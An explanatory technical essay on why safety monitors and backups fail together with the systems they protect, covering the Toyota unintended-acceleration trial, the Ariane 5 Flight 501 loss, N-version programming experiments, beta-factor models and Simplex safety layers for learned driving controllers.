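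Bookout and the Schwarz family sued Toyota, and two software experts testified for them in October 2013. Michael Barr, a consultant, had spent about 18 months examining Toyota's source code with a team of engineers. Philip Koopman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had not seen the code and testified about the design and how Toyota developed it. Most of what the public knows about the software comes from these two witnesses and an earlier NASA study, and much of it is therefore one side's evidence in a lawsuit.

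### Two chips, 24 tasks and four layers

In a car with an electronic throttle, software rather than a cable connects the accelerator pedal to the engine. Two sensors measure the pedal's position, the software calculates how far to open the throttle (the valve that lets air into the engine), and a motor moves the valve. A computer fault can therefore open the throttle without any action by the driver.

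*2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, the slides for Barr's testimony, describes 24 tasks, which are small programs that share the main processor under an operating system. One of them, known at the trial as Task X because its real name was confidential, calculated the throttle angle from the pedal position and stored it in a variable. The motor control task read this variable and moved the valve. Task X also handled cruise control.

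Toyota had four layers of protection:

1. *Mirroring.* The software kept a second copy of many important variables, so that a difference between the copies would reveal an error.
2. *Fail-safe modes.* Three "limp home" modes restricted the throttle when the pedal sensors seemed unreliable. A fourth mode limited engine speed at idle to 2,500 revolutions per minute, and a fifth switched the engine off.
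3. *A watchdog timer.* It restarted the main processor unless the software reset it regularly.
4. *The monitor chip.* This second processor, called ESP-B2, ran software from the supplier Denso and could cut the throttle or stall the engine.

In runtime safety terms, Task X was the controller, the fail-safe modes were the fallback, and the watchdog and the second chip were monitors. Barr argued that a single fault could get past all four layers, though he didn't dispute that they existed.

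### How one changed bit gets past the layers

The operating system kept a table in memory with one bit for each task. A task ran only while its bit was set. Suppose that the bit for Task X changes from 1 to 0 while the car is moving:

1. Nothing detects the change. Toyota did not mirror the operating system's own data, and the main processor's memory had no hardware to detect or correct errors.
2. The operating system stops running Task X, while the other 23 tasks continue.
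3. The throttle variable keeps its last value. The motor control task goes on reading it and holds the valve in that position, whatever the driver does with the accelerator.
4. None of the five fail-safe modes can start, because the code for all five is in Task X. Most of the car's diagnostic trouble codes depend on the same task, so the fault may also leave no record.
5. The watchdog doesn't restart the processor, because a timer interrupt keeps resetting it.
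6. The monitor chip has three checks called "system guards". They don't use the driver's intention, so they find nothing wrong with a motor that obeys an outdated command.

That leaves one more check on the monitor chip, which depends on what the driver does with the brake.

The throttle variable had no mirror copy either. This mattered less while Task X was running, because the software recalculated the variable every 8 ms and overwrote any wrong value. After Task X died, a second memory error could open the throttle further, and the new value would stay there.

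### Where a changed bit could come from

Radiation can flip a bit in any chip. Koopman (2014), in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety*, estimates how often such random hardware faults would be dangerous. He assumes that each chip has one fault per 100,000 hours and that 2 per cent of faults are dangerous, which gives 0.2 dangerous faults per million hours. Toyota built about 430,000 Camrys a year. If each is driven for an hour a day, one year's cars would run for 157 million hours a year and have about 31 dangerous faults, or one every 11.6 days.

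This is a rough estimate for dangerous faults in general. Only a small share of them would hit the bit for Task X, and the fail-safes would catch many of the others. But it explains why road tests would be unlikely to find the problem. Toyota drove about 35 million miles in tests, which is a million hours at an average of 35 miles an hour. At Koopman's rate, that many hours would produce 0.2 dangerous faults.

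Software can also corrupt memory. NASA found more than 11,000 variables that the program could both read and write, and 82 per cent of all data objects were open to every task. Barr was particularly concerned about the *stack*, the area of memory where functions keep their temporary data. Toyota had calculated that the software used at most 41 per cent of the stack's 4,096 bytes, but Barr calculated 94 per cent, which leaves about 250 bytes. His figure excludes functions that call themselves, whose memory use is hard to bound. The operating system's data came directly after the stack, so an overflow would have overwritten the data that kept the tasks running.

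Barr's slides list several other kinds of defect that can corrupt memory, but they don't report a case in which one of them switched off Task X in a car on the road.

### Killing the tasks one at a time

Engineers on both sides deliberately stopped tasks to see what happened when one died. The tests therefore show the effects of a task's death but not how often one would occur. The table groups the results in Barr's slides, which draw on these tests and on the source code.

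| Result after the task died | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Not detected in at least one vehicle test | 15 |
| Monitor chip's brake echo check acted, but only after the driver moved a pedal | 3 |
| Engine stalled for mechanical reasons | 2 |
| System guards stalled the engine after the accelerator moved | 1 |
| Communication check stalled the engine | 1 |
| Immobiliser stalled the engine | 1 |
| Watchdog restarted the computer | 1 |

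The watchdog caught only one of the 24 task deaths, and Barr argued that it should have caught them all. The 15 undetected deaths were not equally dangerous. Eight were in tasks that switched the ignition spark on or off for one cylinder, and losing one of these would presumably make the engine run badly rather than open the throttle. The tests covered only single deaths in a few driving situations, while 24 tasks have 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible combinations of running and dead tasks.

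Task X is one of the three tasks in the second row. In one test, the car was accelerating back to a cruise-control speed of 68 miles an hour when the engineers stopped the task. Task X normally detected when the car reached the set speed, so without it the car kept accelerating, to more than 90. No fail-safe acted for about 30 seconds, until the driver pressed the brake.

In another test, the driver was already pressing both pedals at about 45 miles an hour when Task X died. The accelerator stopped having any effect, and again no fail-safe acted for more than 30 seconds. This time the throttle closed only when the driver took their foot completely off the brake.

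The *brake echo check* explains both results. The main processor sends the state of the brake pedal back to the monitor chip, which compares it with its own reading. If Task X is dead, the main processor keeps sending the old state. The monitor chip can detect this only when the real state changes.

| Brake when Task X dies | What the driver does next | What the monitor chip does |
|---|---|---|
| Released | Presses the brake | Detects a mismatch, closes the throttle after about 0.2 s and stalls the engine about 3 s later |
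| Pressed | Keeps pressing | Nothing |
| Pressed | Pumps the pedal without releasing it fully | Nothing |
| Pressed | Takes the foot off completely | Detects a mismatch and closes the throttle |

In an emergency, few drivers would think of taking their foot off the brake.

The National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics* notes that electronic throttles left the brake and throttle systems independent of each other. But the power assistance for the brakes used vacuum from the engine, which produces little with its throttle wide open, and each pump of the pedal uses some of what is left. Koopman cites government tests in which drivers needed 15 to 44 pounds of force on the pedal to hold a car against a fully open throttle with the vacuum intact, and 175 pounds on average without it. Pumping the brake without fully releasing it would therefore weaken the brakes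 and fail to trigger the echo check.

### A watchdog that requires every task to check in

A watchdog works because it can restart the computer without any action from the failed program. Toyota's fail-safe modes, by contrast, could help only if Task X was still running. If Task X had contained the only code that reset the watchdog, the computer would have restarted when the task died.

Toyota instead reset the watchdog from a timer interrupt. The hardware triggers this interrupt at fixed intervals, and the processor then runs a short routine, no matter which tasks have stopped. The resets therefore showed that the timer and the interrupt routine were working, but gave almost no information about the tasks.

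According to Barr, the watchdog was mainly meant to detect an overloaded processor, and it could allow an overload to last up to 1.5 seconds. At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 40 metres in that time. Koopman points out that a dead task reduces the load, so the death of Task X would make an overload alarm less likely. The operating system also returned error codes that could have revealed a dead task, but Toyota's software discarded most of them.

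In a better design, each task sets its own flag or increases its own counter whenever it completes a cycle. A supervisor program checks all of them at regular intervals, and it resets the watchdog timer and clears the flags only if every task has updated its flag or counter. If any task has not, the timer runs out and the hardware restarts the processor. No other code, such as an interrupt routine, may reset the timer.

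The supervisor needs an expected rate for each task. In 100 ms, a task with a period of 8 ms should finish at least 11 or 12 cycles, depending on when the interval starts and how much the task's finishing time varies. Tasks timed by the engine's rotation have no fixed period. In a four-stroke engine, each cylinder fires once every two revolutions, which is every 40 ms at 3,000 revolutions per minute and every 200 ms at 600. With a fixed limit of 100 ms for such a task, the supervisor would restart the computer whenever the engine idled.

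A restart is a reasonable response for the throttle. It rebuilds the operating system's table and starts all the tasks, and Barr testified that a driver at speed would barely notice the brief drop in engine power. A restart would be much less suitable for a machine that needs uninterrupted control, such as an unstable aircraft, unless another computer could take over.

Even this watchdog would not detect a task that checks in on time but calculates the wrong throttle angle. Detecting that error requires a monitor that compares the engine's behaviour with the driver's commands.

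### A monitor that knows what the driver asked for

The second chip could have done this. Barr proposed adding a rule that it restart the engine computer if the driver is braking and the throttle is not closing. The rule depends on whether the brake is pressed, not on a change in its state, so it would have covered a driver whose foot was already on the brake pedal. Barr said the chip already had the necessary inputs, memory and processing time, so the rule would have added nothing to the cost of each car.

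Toyota later added a similar function, called *brake override*, to some models. It gives the brake priority when the driver presses both pedals. According to Koopman, this function was also part of Task X in the 2010 Camry. It could help a driver whose accelerator was stuck under a floor mat, but it would stop working if the task died.

Koopman wanted greater separation than Barr's rule would provide. The District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) records his view that both of Toyota's chips were in one fault containment region. The pedal had two sensors, but both signals passed through the same input circuit on the monitor chip, which converted voltages into numbers for both processors. A fault there could give both of them the same wrong pedal position. (He called the design "simplex", an engineering term for a system with a single channel, which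 has nothing to do with the Simplex architecture.)

His alternative was a pair of processors with separate inputs. Each reads one pedal sensor and one throttle sensor, and the two compare readings. In his example, readings of 15 and 16 degrees are close enough to accept, but if one processor reads 16 and the other 30, both shut down or restart. They also compare their calculations, so if one stopped updating its throttle command, the two results would differ as soon as the driver moved the accelerator, without the driver having to touch the brake first.

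Separate processors running the same program could still fail together because of a shared bug. Neither design would help a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake, because all the sensors would correctly show that the pedal is pressed.

### Safety code that the manufacturer had not reviewed

Barr's slides quote a 2012 deposition in which a Toyota witness named Ishii said that Toyota did not receive the monitor chip's source code from its supplier and that there would be no design review of it. The monitor chip was the last layer of protection, so its code was part of the trusted base. Toyota could test the finished chip, but its engineers could not read the code to find out which failures it would miss.

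NASA had not received this code either. Barr's team reviewed it during the litigation, and the criticisms in his slides mainly concern what the chip was designed to check. An independent review of the specification might therefore have been as useful as a review of the code. A reviewer who asked what the chip would do after each of the 24 tasks died should have noticed that its response depended on a change in the brake pedal.

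The operating system had a similar problem. Toyota used an uncertified version of OSEK, the car industry's standard for such systems, although certified versions for the Camry's processor were available by 2002. According to Barr, Toyota also did not peer-review its code. Certification alone would not have protected the task table from a flipped bit.

### What NASA found and what it was told

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), commissioned NASA to look for an electronic cause of unintended acceleration in Toyotas. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) covers the throttle hardware, the software, electromagnetic interference and drivers' complaints. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Lawyers Suing Toyota Attack NASA Sudden Unintended Acceleration Study*, NASA's experts found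 no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration.

Ray LaHood, the transportation secretary, went further than NASA's result supported when he announced that there was "no electronic-based cause" for such acceleration in Toyotas. NASA had looked for a cause for ten months without finding one, but both Barr and Koopman stress that it did not rule one out.

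Some of NASA's information was also wrong or missing, according to Barr.

| Subject | What NASA believed or received | What Barr reported for the 2005 Camry |
|---|---|---|
| Error detection in the main processor's memory | Present | Absent |
| Mirroring of critical variables | Always done | Missing for the throttle command and the operating system's data |
| Maximum use of the stack | 41 per cent | 94 per cent, plus recursion |
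| Monitor chip's source code | Not provided | Reviewed |

Safety Research & Strategies reports testimony that Toyota supplied the false information about error detection in an e-mail. Engineers who believe that hardware will catch flipped bits have less reason to investigate their effects. These corrections weaken NASA's negative result, but they don't show that a software fault caused any particular crash.

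NHTSA had its own reasons for suspecting drivers. According to the National Academies, NHTSA investigators had studied such complaints for decades, and any physical evidence they found pointed to causes such as floor mats and sticking pedals. When they found none, and the driver reported that the brakes had failed at the same moment, they usually concluded that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. Drivers do make this mistake. But a dead task would also leave no physical evidence, and the engine would run normally after a restart, so the lack of evidence doesn't show which of the two happened.

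The agency also limited its search to defects that had caused failures or were likely to. It did not see searching cars for possible electronic weaknesses as part of its mission. The designer of a safety layer, however, has to consider faults that have not yet happened.

### The disputed cause of the crash

The tests show that, in this design, one dead task could disable the driver's control of the throttle along with all five fail-safe modes, and that in some situations the remaining protection did not act for at least half a minute. They do not establish whether this happened in Bookout's car.

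Toyota blamed the driver. Its lawyer suggested that she had pumped the accelerator instead of the brake and noticed too late. Toyota's software expert testified that no realistic fault in the throttle system explained the crash and that the fail-safes would catch any realistic failure.

Barr concluded that the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause. He relied partly on evidence outside the software. The skid marks indicated braking, the car should have stopped sooner with a closed throttle, photographs showed no trapped floor mat, and inspections found no mechanical fault. He conceded he could not identify the specific software defect with complete certainty. In a statement after the verdict, which the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013) reproduces, he wrote more confidently that his team had found the specific defects NASA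 could not.

This theory is weakest in explaining how a dead task could leave the throttle open during braking. If Task X died while Bookout was pressing the accelerator, the throttle would have stayed open. But when she moved her foot to the brake, the echo check should have closed it within about 0.2 seconds. If she was already braking when the task died, she had presumably released the accelerator, and Task X would have set the throttle to idle within milliseconds of that, before it died.

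Task X's death therefore cannot by itself explain the crash unless the driver was pressing both pedals, and Barr assumed that she had not misused them. On that assumption, either the echo check must also have failed, or a second memory error must have opened the throttle while she was braking. Barr considered both possible, testifying that the check was not fully reliable and comparing memory corruption to a ricocheting bullet that can hit several places. However, the check worked as designed in the tests he presented, and he did not identify a bug that had changed the throttle variable. The design weakness is well supported, but the public evidence doesn't show that either of these further failures occurred.

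The law did not require that degree of proof, because a civil jury has to decide only which explanation is more likely. In an exchange among safety engineers, Squair (2017, *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*) objected that a critic of the verdict was in effect demanding proof beyond reasonable doubt, the standard for criminal trials.

The jury found for the plaintiffs and awarded $1.5 million each to Bookout and the Schwarz family. It also found that Toyota had acted with "reckless disregard" for the rights of others (Bagnara, 2021, *On the Toyota UA Case and Liability*). Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages, and then began a process to settle about 300 other injury claims. It continued to deny that its throttle system was defective. In 2014, Toyota paid $1.2 billion to resolve a criminal investigation, which concerned statements about floor mats and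 sticking pedals, not the software.

Earlier that month, a federal judge in California had ruled on similar evidence in a case about Ida Starr St. John's crash in another 2005 Camry. According to the summary in Midpage's *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices* (2013), the judge excluded testimony about a particular "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested it but had not. He still allowed the design defect claim to go to trial. Under the governing Georgia law, the plaintiff did not have to identify one precise defect if there was evidence of a malfunction and the car could not record its own failures.

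## When the backup fails with the primary: Ariane 5 and the multi-version experiment

Toyota's fail-safes ran inside the task they were meant to check. The designers of the Ariane 5 rocket avoided that mistake by giving its guidance sensor a backup in a separate unit with its own computer. On the first flight, on 4 June 1996, the two units failed within a tenth of a second of each other because they ran the same program. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into the flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number too large for its place in memory.

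### A number that no longer fitted

An inertial reference system measures a rocket's orientation and motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers. Ariane 5 carried two, one active and one on standby, with identical hardware and software. The main computer used the active unit's data to steer the engine nozzles and would switch to the standby if the active unit failed.

Part of the software aligned the sensors before launch and calculated a quantity called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed. The alignment kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, though it no longer served a purpose. On Ariane 4, this had allowed the launch team to resume an interrupted countdown without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They had used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the engineers kept it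 so that the two rockets would have the same software.

The program converted the horizontal bias from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the value always fitted. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast. Counting from the ignition command for the main engine, this is what happened:

1. At 36.7 seconds, the value in the standby unit exceeded the limit. The conversion raised an exception, which is a signal that an operation has failed, and the unit's processor shut down.
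2. About 0.05 seconds later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. The main computer could not switch to the standby, which had already stopped.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data about its own failure. The main computer treated this as flight data and calculated a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred.
4. The nozzles swung to their limits, and the rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel.
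5. At about 39 seconds, aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment function would have stopped by itself at 47 seconds, about ten seconds after it destroyed the rocket. ESA's summary of the findings, *Ariane 501* (1996), describes the two failures as simultaneous.

### Designing only for random faults

The engineers deliberately left the conversion unprotected because each check adds to the processor's load, which they wanted to keep below 80 per cent. Their analysis had identified seven variables that could cause such an error. They protected four and left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large margin would keep the values in range. The board found no sign that anyone had tested this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory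 out of the unit's requirements.

A ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the error. The project had planned to include the real units in its full-flight simulations, but in 1992 it decided to use software models instead, partly because it considered the units already qualified.

The overflow would have been harmless if the processor had kept running, but the specification required it to shut down after any exception. Shutting down makes sense after a random hardware fault, because a healthy unit can take over from the damaged one, but it doesn't work when both units contain the same software fault. The rule turned off two units whose hardware was working, and the board blamed a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". Restarting, which Barr recommended for Toyota's dead throttle task, was not an option because the unit could not work out the rocket's orientation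 again in flight.

The supplier had followed the specification, but the specification was wrong about both the shutdown and the trajectory, so better verification of the code against it would not have been enough. An overflow check like CopilotVerifier's might not have helped either, because it accepts the limits that engineers declare, and these engineers thought their limits were correct.

The board recommended switching off every function a flight doesn't need, putting trajectory data into specifications and tests, and never letting a sensor stop sending its best estimate. It also wanted engineers to assume software is faulty until accepted methods show it is correct.

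### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Another possible remedy is to run different software in the backup. *Design diversity* means using components that do the same job in different ways, so that they don't contain the same design error. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the proposal to 1978 and reports new interest now that language models can write many versions cheaply, although versions from similar models may share errors.

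The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently, meaning that one version's failure on an input does not make another's more likely. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small missile-defence program that reads simulated radar echoes, evaluates 15 geometric conditions and determines whether to launch an interceptor. The students could consult textbooks but not discuss the work with each other.

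Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not remove the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a 28th program, which had already passed several million tests. They estimated that the million inputs, which represented unusual radar events, would correspond to about twenty years of operation.

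The programs were individually reliable, with six never failing and the worst failing on fewer than 1 per cent of inputs. However, two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight versions failed. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 joint failures. The difference is 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

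The excess varied greatly from pair to pair. In the table, the expected number is the product of the two failure counts divided by a million.

| Versions | Failures of each | Joint failures expected | Joint failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.1 | 325 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11.1 | 15 |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 |

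Version 20 would have been useless as a backup for version 8 because it failed every time version 8 did, even though their programmers worked at different universities. Version 24, by contrast, never failed together with any of the nine Virginia programs.

About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, for example, a program can calculate the angle between them, which must be 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one of their programs failed on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results when the computer rounds the numbers. That mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program but only eight joint failures. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity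 in the specification that would explain such errors. Some parts of a problem are harder than others, and people tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

### The criticism and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that the student programmers had worked without a proper development method, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow real diversity. They also reported that identical faults were rare in their own six-version experiment.

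In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests only checked whether a program could enter the experiment, after its programmers had done their own testing. Both sides' programs were small by industrial standards. UCLA's specification was longer, at 64 pages, but it partly prescribed the algorithms, which reduced diversity. One programmer with more than ten years of professional experience made errors that led to joint failures with the program of a student who had none.

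Knight and Leveson's most important point is that a low number of identical faults doesn't establish that programs fail independently. A voter compares the programs' outputs, and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign that the UCLA group had tested for independence.

The reply comes from one party to the dispute, but other researchers had by then repeated the result. In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities. The programs were written by a method close to UCLA's, and the group also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

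Neither experiment shows that diversity is useless. According to the reply, a single version in the 1986 experiment failed on average 7 times in 10,000, and a majority vote among three versions failed 4 times in 100,000, about 17 times less often. If the versions had failed independently, the vote would have failed about once in a million, so the actual failure rate was nearly 40 times the predicted one.

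### The β-factor

A safety layer faces the same problem with two components. An accident happens if the advanced controller does something dangerous and the layer fails to stop it. Suppose that each fails with probability p = 10⁻⁴ per demand, where a demand is a situation that requires a correct response. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is

p² = 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸.

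Now suppose that a fraction β of each side's failures comes from causes that disable both. The joint probability becomes

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With β = 0.05, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁶ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻⁹. Shared causes therefore account for almost all of the failure probability, and the layer is about 500 times more likely to fail than it would be if the failures were independent.

| β | Both sides fail | Compared with independence |
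|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 times |
| 0.07 | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 700 times |
| 0.4 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 4,000 times |
| 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 times |

The value 0.05 is illustrative and probably optimistic. Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, cites earlier work on hardware in which the available data ranged from 0.07 to 0.4. The bottom row describes a fault like Ariane's, where a backup with identical software adds no protection.

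Shared causes also reduce the benefit of making each side more reliable. If both sides become ten times more reliable, the probability that both fail falls a hundredfold under independence but only about tenfold when β is fixed. For that probability to reach 10⁻⁸ with β = 0.05, each side would have to fail no more than about twice in ten million demands.

For hardware, engineers can estimate β from operating records. If a fleet of paired pumps has had 200 pump failures, and in 10 of them the same cause also disabled the other pump in the pair, β is about 10/200 = 0.05. When there are too few records, engineers may score a design on features such as physical separation and use the score to assign β. *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) compares the variants of this method.

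*An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor method to software in digital control systems. It traces a common-cause failure to a shared cause and a *coupling mechanism*, which exposes several components to that cause. On Ariane 5, the shared cause was the unprotected conversion, and the coupling mechanism was that the primary and backup ran the same program on the same trajectory.

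The estimate is much weaker for software. There are hardly any records to use, because joint failures are rare and each new program is a new design. At a joint rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, a tester would see one joint failure in 200,000 demands on average and would need millions of demands for a usable estimate. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need.

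A value of β from one pair of programs is also a poor guide to the next pair. In Knight and Leveson's data, version 20 failed every time version 8 did, while version 24 never failed when version 8 did. Even within one pair, the fraction depends on which version's failures are the denominator. The 323 joint failures were 100 per cent of version 8's failures but 35 per cent of version 20's. β may also change as the software improves. Littlewood points out that testing might remove mainly the faults found in only one version, which would raise the shared fraction of those that remain.

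### Difficult inputs

Two programs can fail together without any contact between their authors and without an identical fault. Littlewood explains this with a model by Eckhardt and Lee, in which inputs differ in difficulty. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions developed separately then both fail with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the prediction under independence. The variance is never negative, so any variation in difficulty makes joint failures more likely than independence predicts.

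Suppose that one input in 500 is difficult, that each version independently has a 5 per cent chance of failing on a difficult input, and that neither ever fails on the rest. Each version's failure probability is then 0.002 × 0.05 = 10⁻⁴, and the probability that both fail is 0.002 × 0.05² = 5 × 10⁻⁶. These are the same numbers as in the β calculation, although this example assumes no common fault. If one version fails, the input must be difficult, so the other has a 5 per cent chance of failing too.

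The model assumes that the same inputs are difficult for both versions. If the versions use deliberately different methods, the variance term becomes a covariance, which can be negative. Littlewood shows that this forced diversity could in theory make joint failures rarer than they would be under independence, because one version would be strongest where the other is weakest. The Simplex architecture is a form of forced diversity, since it pairs a complex controller with a simple one. But this helps only to the extent that the two differ, and they often share inputs.

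### What a learned controller and its monitor may share

For a neural network, difficult inputs include conditions that were rare in its training data. If engineers train a second network on the same data to check the first, both may fail to detect an overturned lorry because the data contained none. If the controller and its monitor share a sensor, like the pendulum's angle sensor, a fault in it can also give both the same wrong reading.

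A shared *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of actions, is harder to notice. If the model underestimates braking distances on ice, a controller that plans with it will choose too high a speed, and a monitor that predicts with it will approve the plan. Black-Box Simplex does not remove this risk, because its guarantee depends on an accurate prediction model, whatever proposes the plan.

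Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, make this argument for a system that their company, MSBAI, builds for engineering and space operations. They note that when one language model checks another's work, the two often share a training lineage and miss the same errors. A model's confidence in its own output can't replace an independent check, because that confidence can be high even when the model is wrong about conditions its training didn't cover. In their design, learned models only propose actions. A rules engine checks the proposals against fixed limits, and conventional physics software makes the final decision.

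### Perception Simplex: different algorithms, same light

Keeping the monitor independent of the controller is difficult in perception, because the monitor can't prevent a collision with an obstacle it doesn't detect. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs a car's learned object detector with a conventional geometric algorithm. The algorithm uses LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams, to find places where the surface rises too steeply to be road, without identifying what is there. If it detects an obstacle that the learned detector has missed and the car might hit, the safety layer brakes.

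The simple algorithm's advantage is that its limits can be calculated. At distance x, it detects every obstacle at least ax + b high, where a and b depend on the sensor and the settings. This gives a guaranteed detection distance for obstacles of a given height, and hence a safe speed, by the same calculation as for the car and the wall. In the paper's simulation, the maximum safe speed for an obstacle 0.75 m high was 17.71 m/s, or 64 km/h, which implies a stopping distance of about 21 m.

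That limit is slightly too high. It is based on a computing delay of 10 ms, but in the paper's measurements the safety layer took up to 38 ms to detect obstacles and another 10 ms to respond. At 17.71 m/s, the extra delay adds about 0.7 m of travel, and the safety margin was only 0.1 m.

Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on real recordings of 16 clear-weather scenes, which contained 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison flagged 163 of these obstacles as possibly missed, but the researchers inspected them by hand and concluded that the algorithm had detected them all. Most of the discrepancies came from reference boxes drawn larger than the obstacle. The researchers also ran 2,400 simulations, a third of them with missed detections injected into the learned side. Below the speed limit, the car did as well as one that braked from the first moment.

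These simulations put faults into one side only, so they provide no evidence about shared faults. The obvious shared fault is bad weather. The guarantee requires every laser beam that hits something solid within range to return a usable signal. By the paper's rule of thumb, haze cuts the sensor's range to a tenth and dense fog cuts it to a hundredth. The simulated LiDAR's range would fall from 100 m to 10 m in haze, where the safe speed is about 12 m/s, and to 1 m in dense fog, where it is about 3.6 m/s. A learned detector that relies on the same LiDAR would deteriorate at the same time. The layer can still protect the car, but only if something else measures the visibility correctly and the car slows down. Bansal and colleagues leave that measurement to other work. They acknowledge that the algorithm cannot directly overcome this limitation of LiDAR, and they propose adding other kinds of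 sensor.

### Synergistic Simplex: when the monitor trusts the network

Perception Simplex also brakes too often, because it has no lane information and may stop for a car parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) proposes letting the two sides cooperate in both directions.

When the learned planner misses an obstacle, the safety layer reports it to the planner and lets it try again. The layer then checks the new plan and brakes if it is unsafe. The verified safety layer therefore keeps the final decision, provided that the second attempt leaves enough time to brake. In tests with a planner that could accept such information, the car completed 29 of 39 routes instead of stopping at the obstacle.

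The other direction is riskier. The safety layer uses the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to decide how seriously to take an obstacle. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in neighbouring lanes, and ignores the rest. The paper reports these results for an obstacle close to the car's lane, with ten runs for each design:

| Design | Collisions | Routes completed | Average time when completed |
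|---|---|---|---|
| Learned controller alone | 0 | 100% | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 | 10% | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 | 70% | 15.1 s |

This is a large gain in usefulness but not evidence of safety, since the unprotected controller didn't collide either. When an obstacle was in the car's own lane, the unprotected controller crashed in every run, and both safety layers stopped the car every time.

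Bansal and colleagues prove that using the lane estimate preserves the original guarantee, which covers cases where only obstacle detection fails. The proof requires lane detection to be "independent" of obstacle detection. They draw the software as a graph, with an arrow from each function to those that use its output, and call two functions independent if no path of arrows leads from one to the other.

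This property is much weaker than statistical independence. Lane and obstacle detection have no path between them, but they use the same camera and LiDAR data, and in the experiments both outputs came from the same neural network. Glare or an unfamiliar road surface could corrupt both. The paper forbids the safety layer from using any function whose output feeds the obstacle detector, because one fault could then disable both sides. But the definition doesn't exclude a fault in a processing stage that feeds both detectors, which could reach the safety layer through the lane estimate.

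The paper does compare the designs when both detectors fail. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads directly to an unsafe action, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe action is

- f₁ under Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ under Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ with no safety layer.

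With invented values of 0.1 for f₁ and 0.5 for the others, these come to 0.10, 0.325 and 0.55. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, but the formula doesn't keep it small. If a lane error always misleads the safety layer, f₃ is 1 and the layer adds no protection to the learned controller.

How much this matters depends on β, how often the two detectors fail together. The experiments could not measure β because they assumed correct lane estimates, working sensors and stationary obstacles. The paper's defence is that a car with wrong lane estimates is already in danger, as it would be with broken brakes. That is true, but such a car still benefits from a layer that stops it before it hits something, and in Perception Simplex a lane error couldn't switch that layer off.

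A more cautious design would use the learned estimate only to add restrictions. The monitor could brake earlier when the network detects a hazard, but could never ignore an obstacle because of the network's output. An error in the network would cause some unnecessary stops without removing any protection. This would not solve the problem of the car parked in the next lane, because the monitor would still have to know where the lane ends. It would need that information from a source that doesn't fail with the network, such as a surveyed map combined with a separate position sensor.

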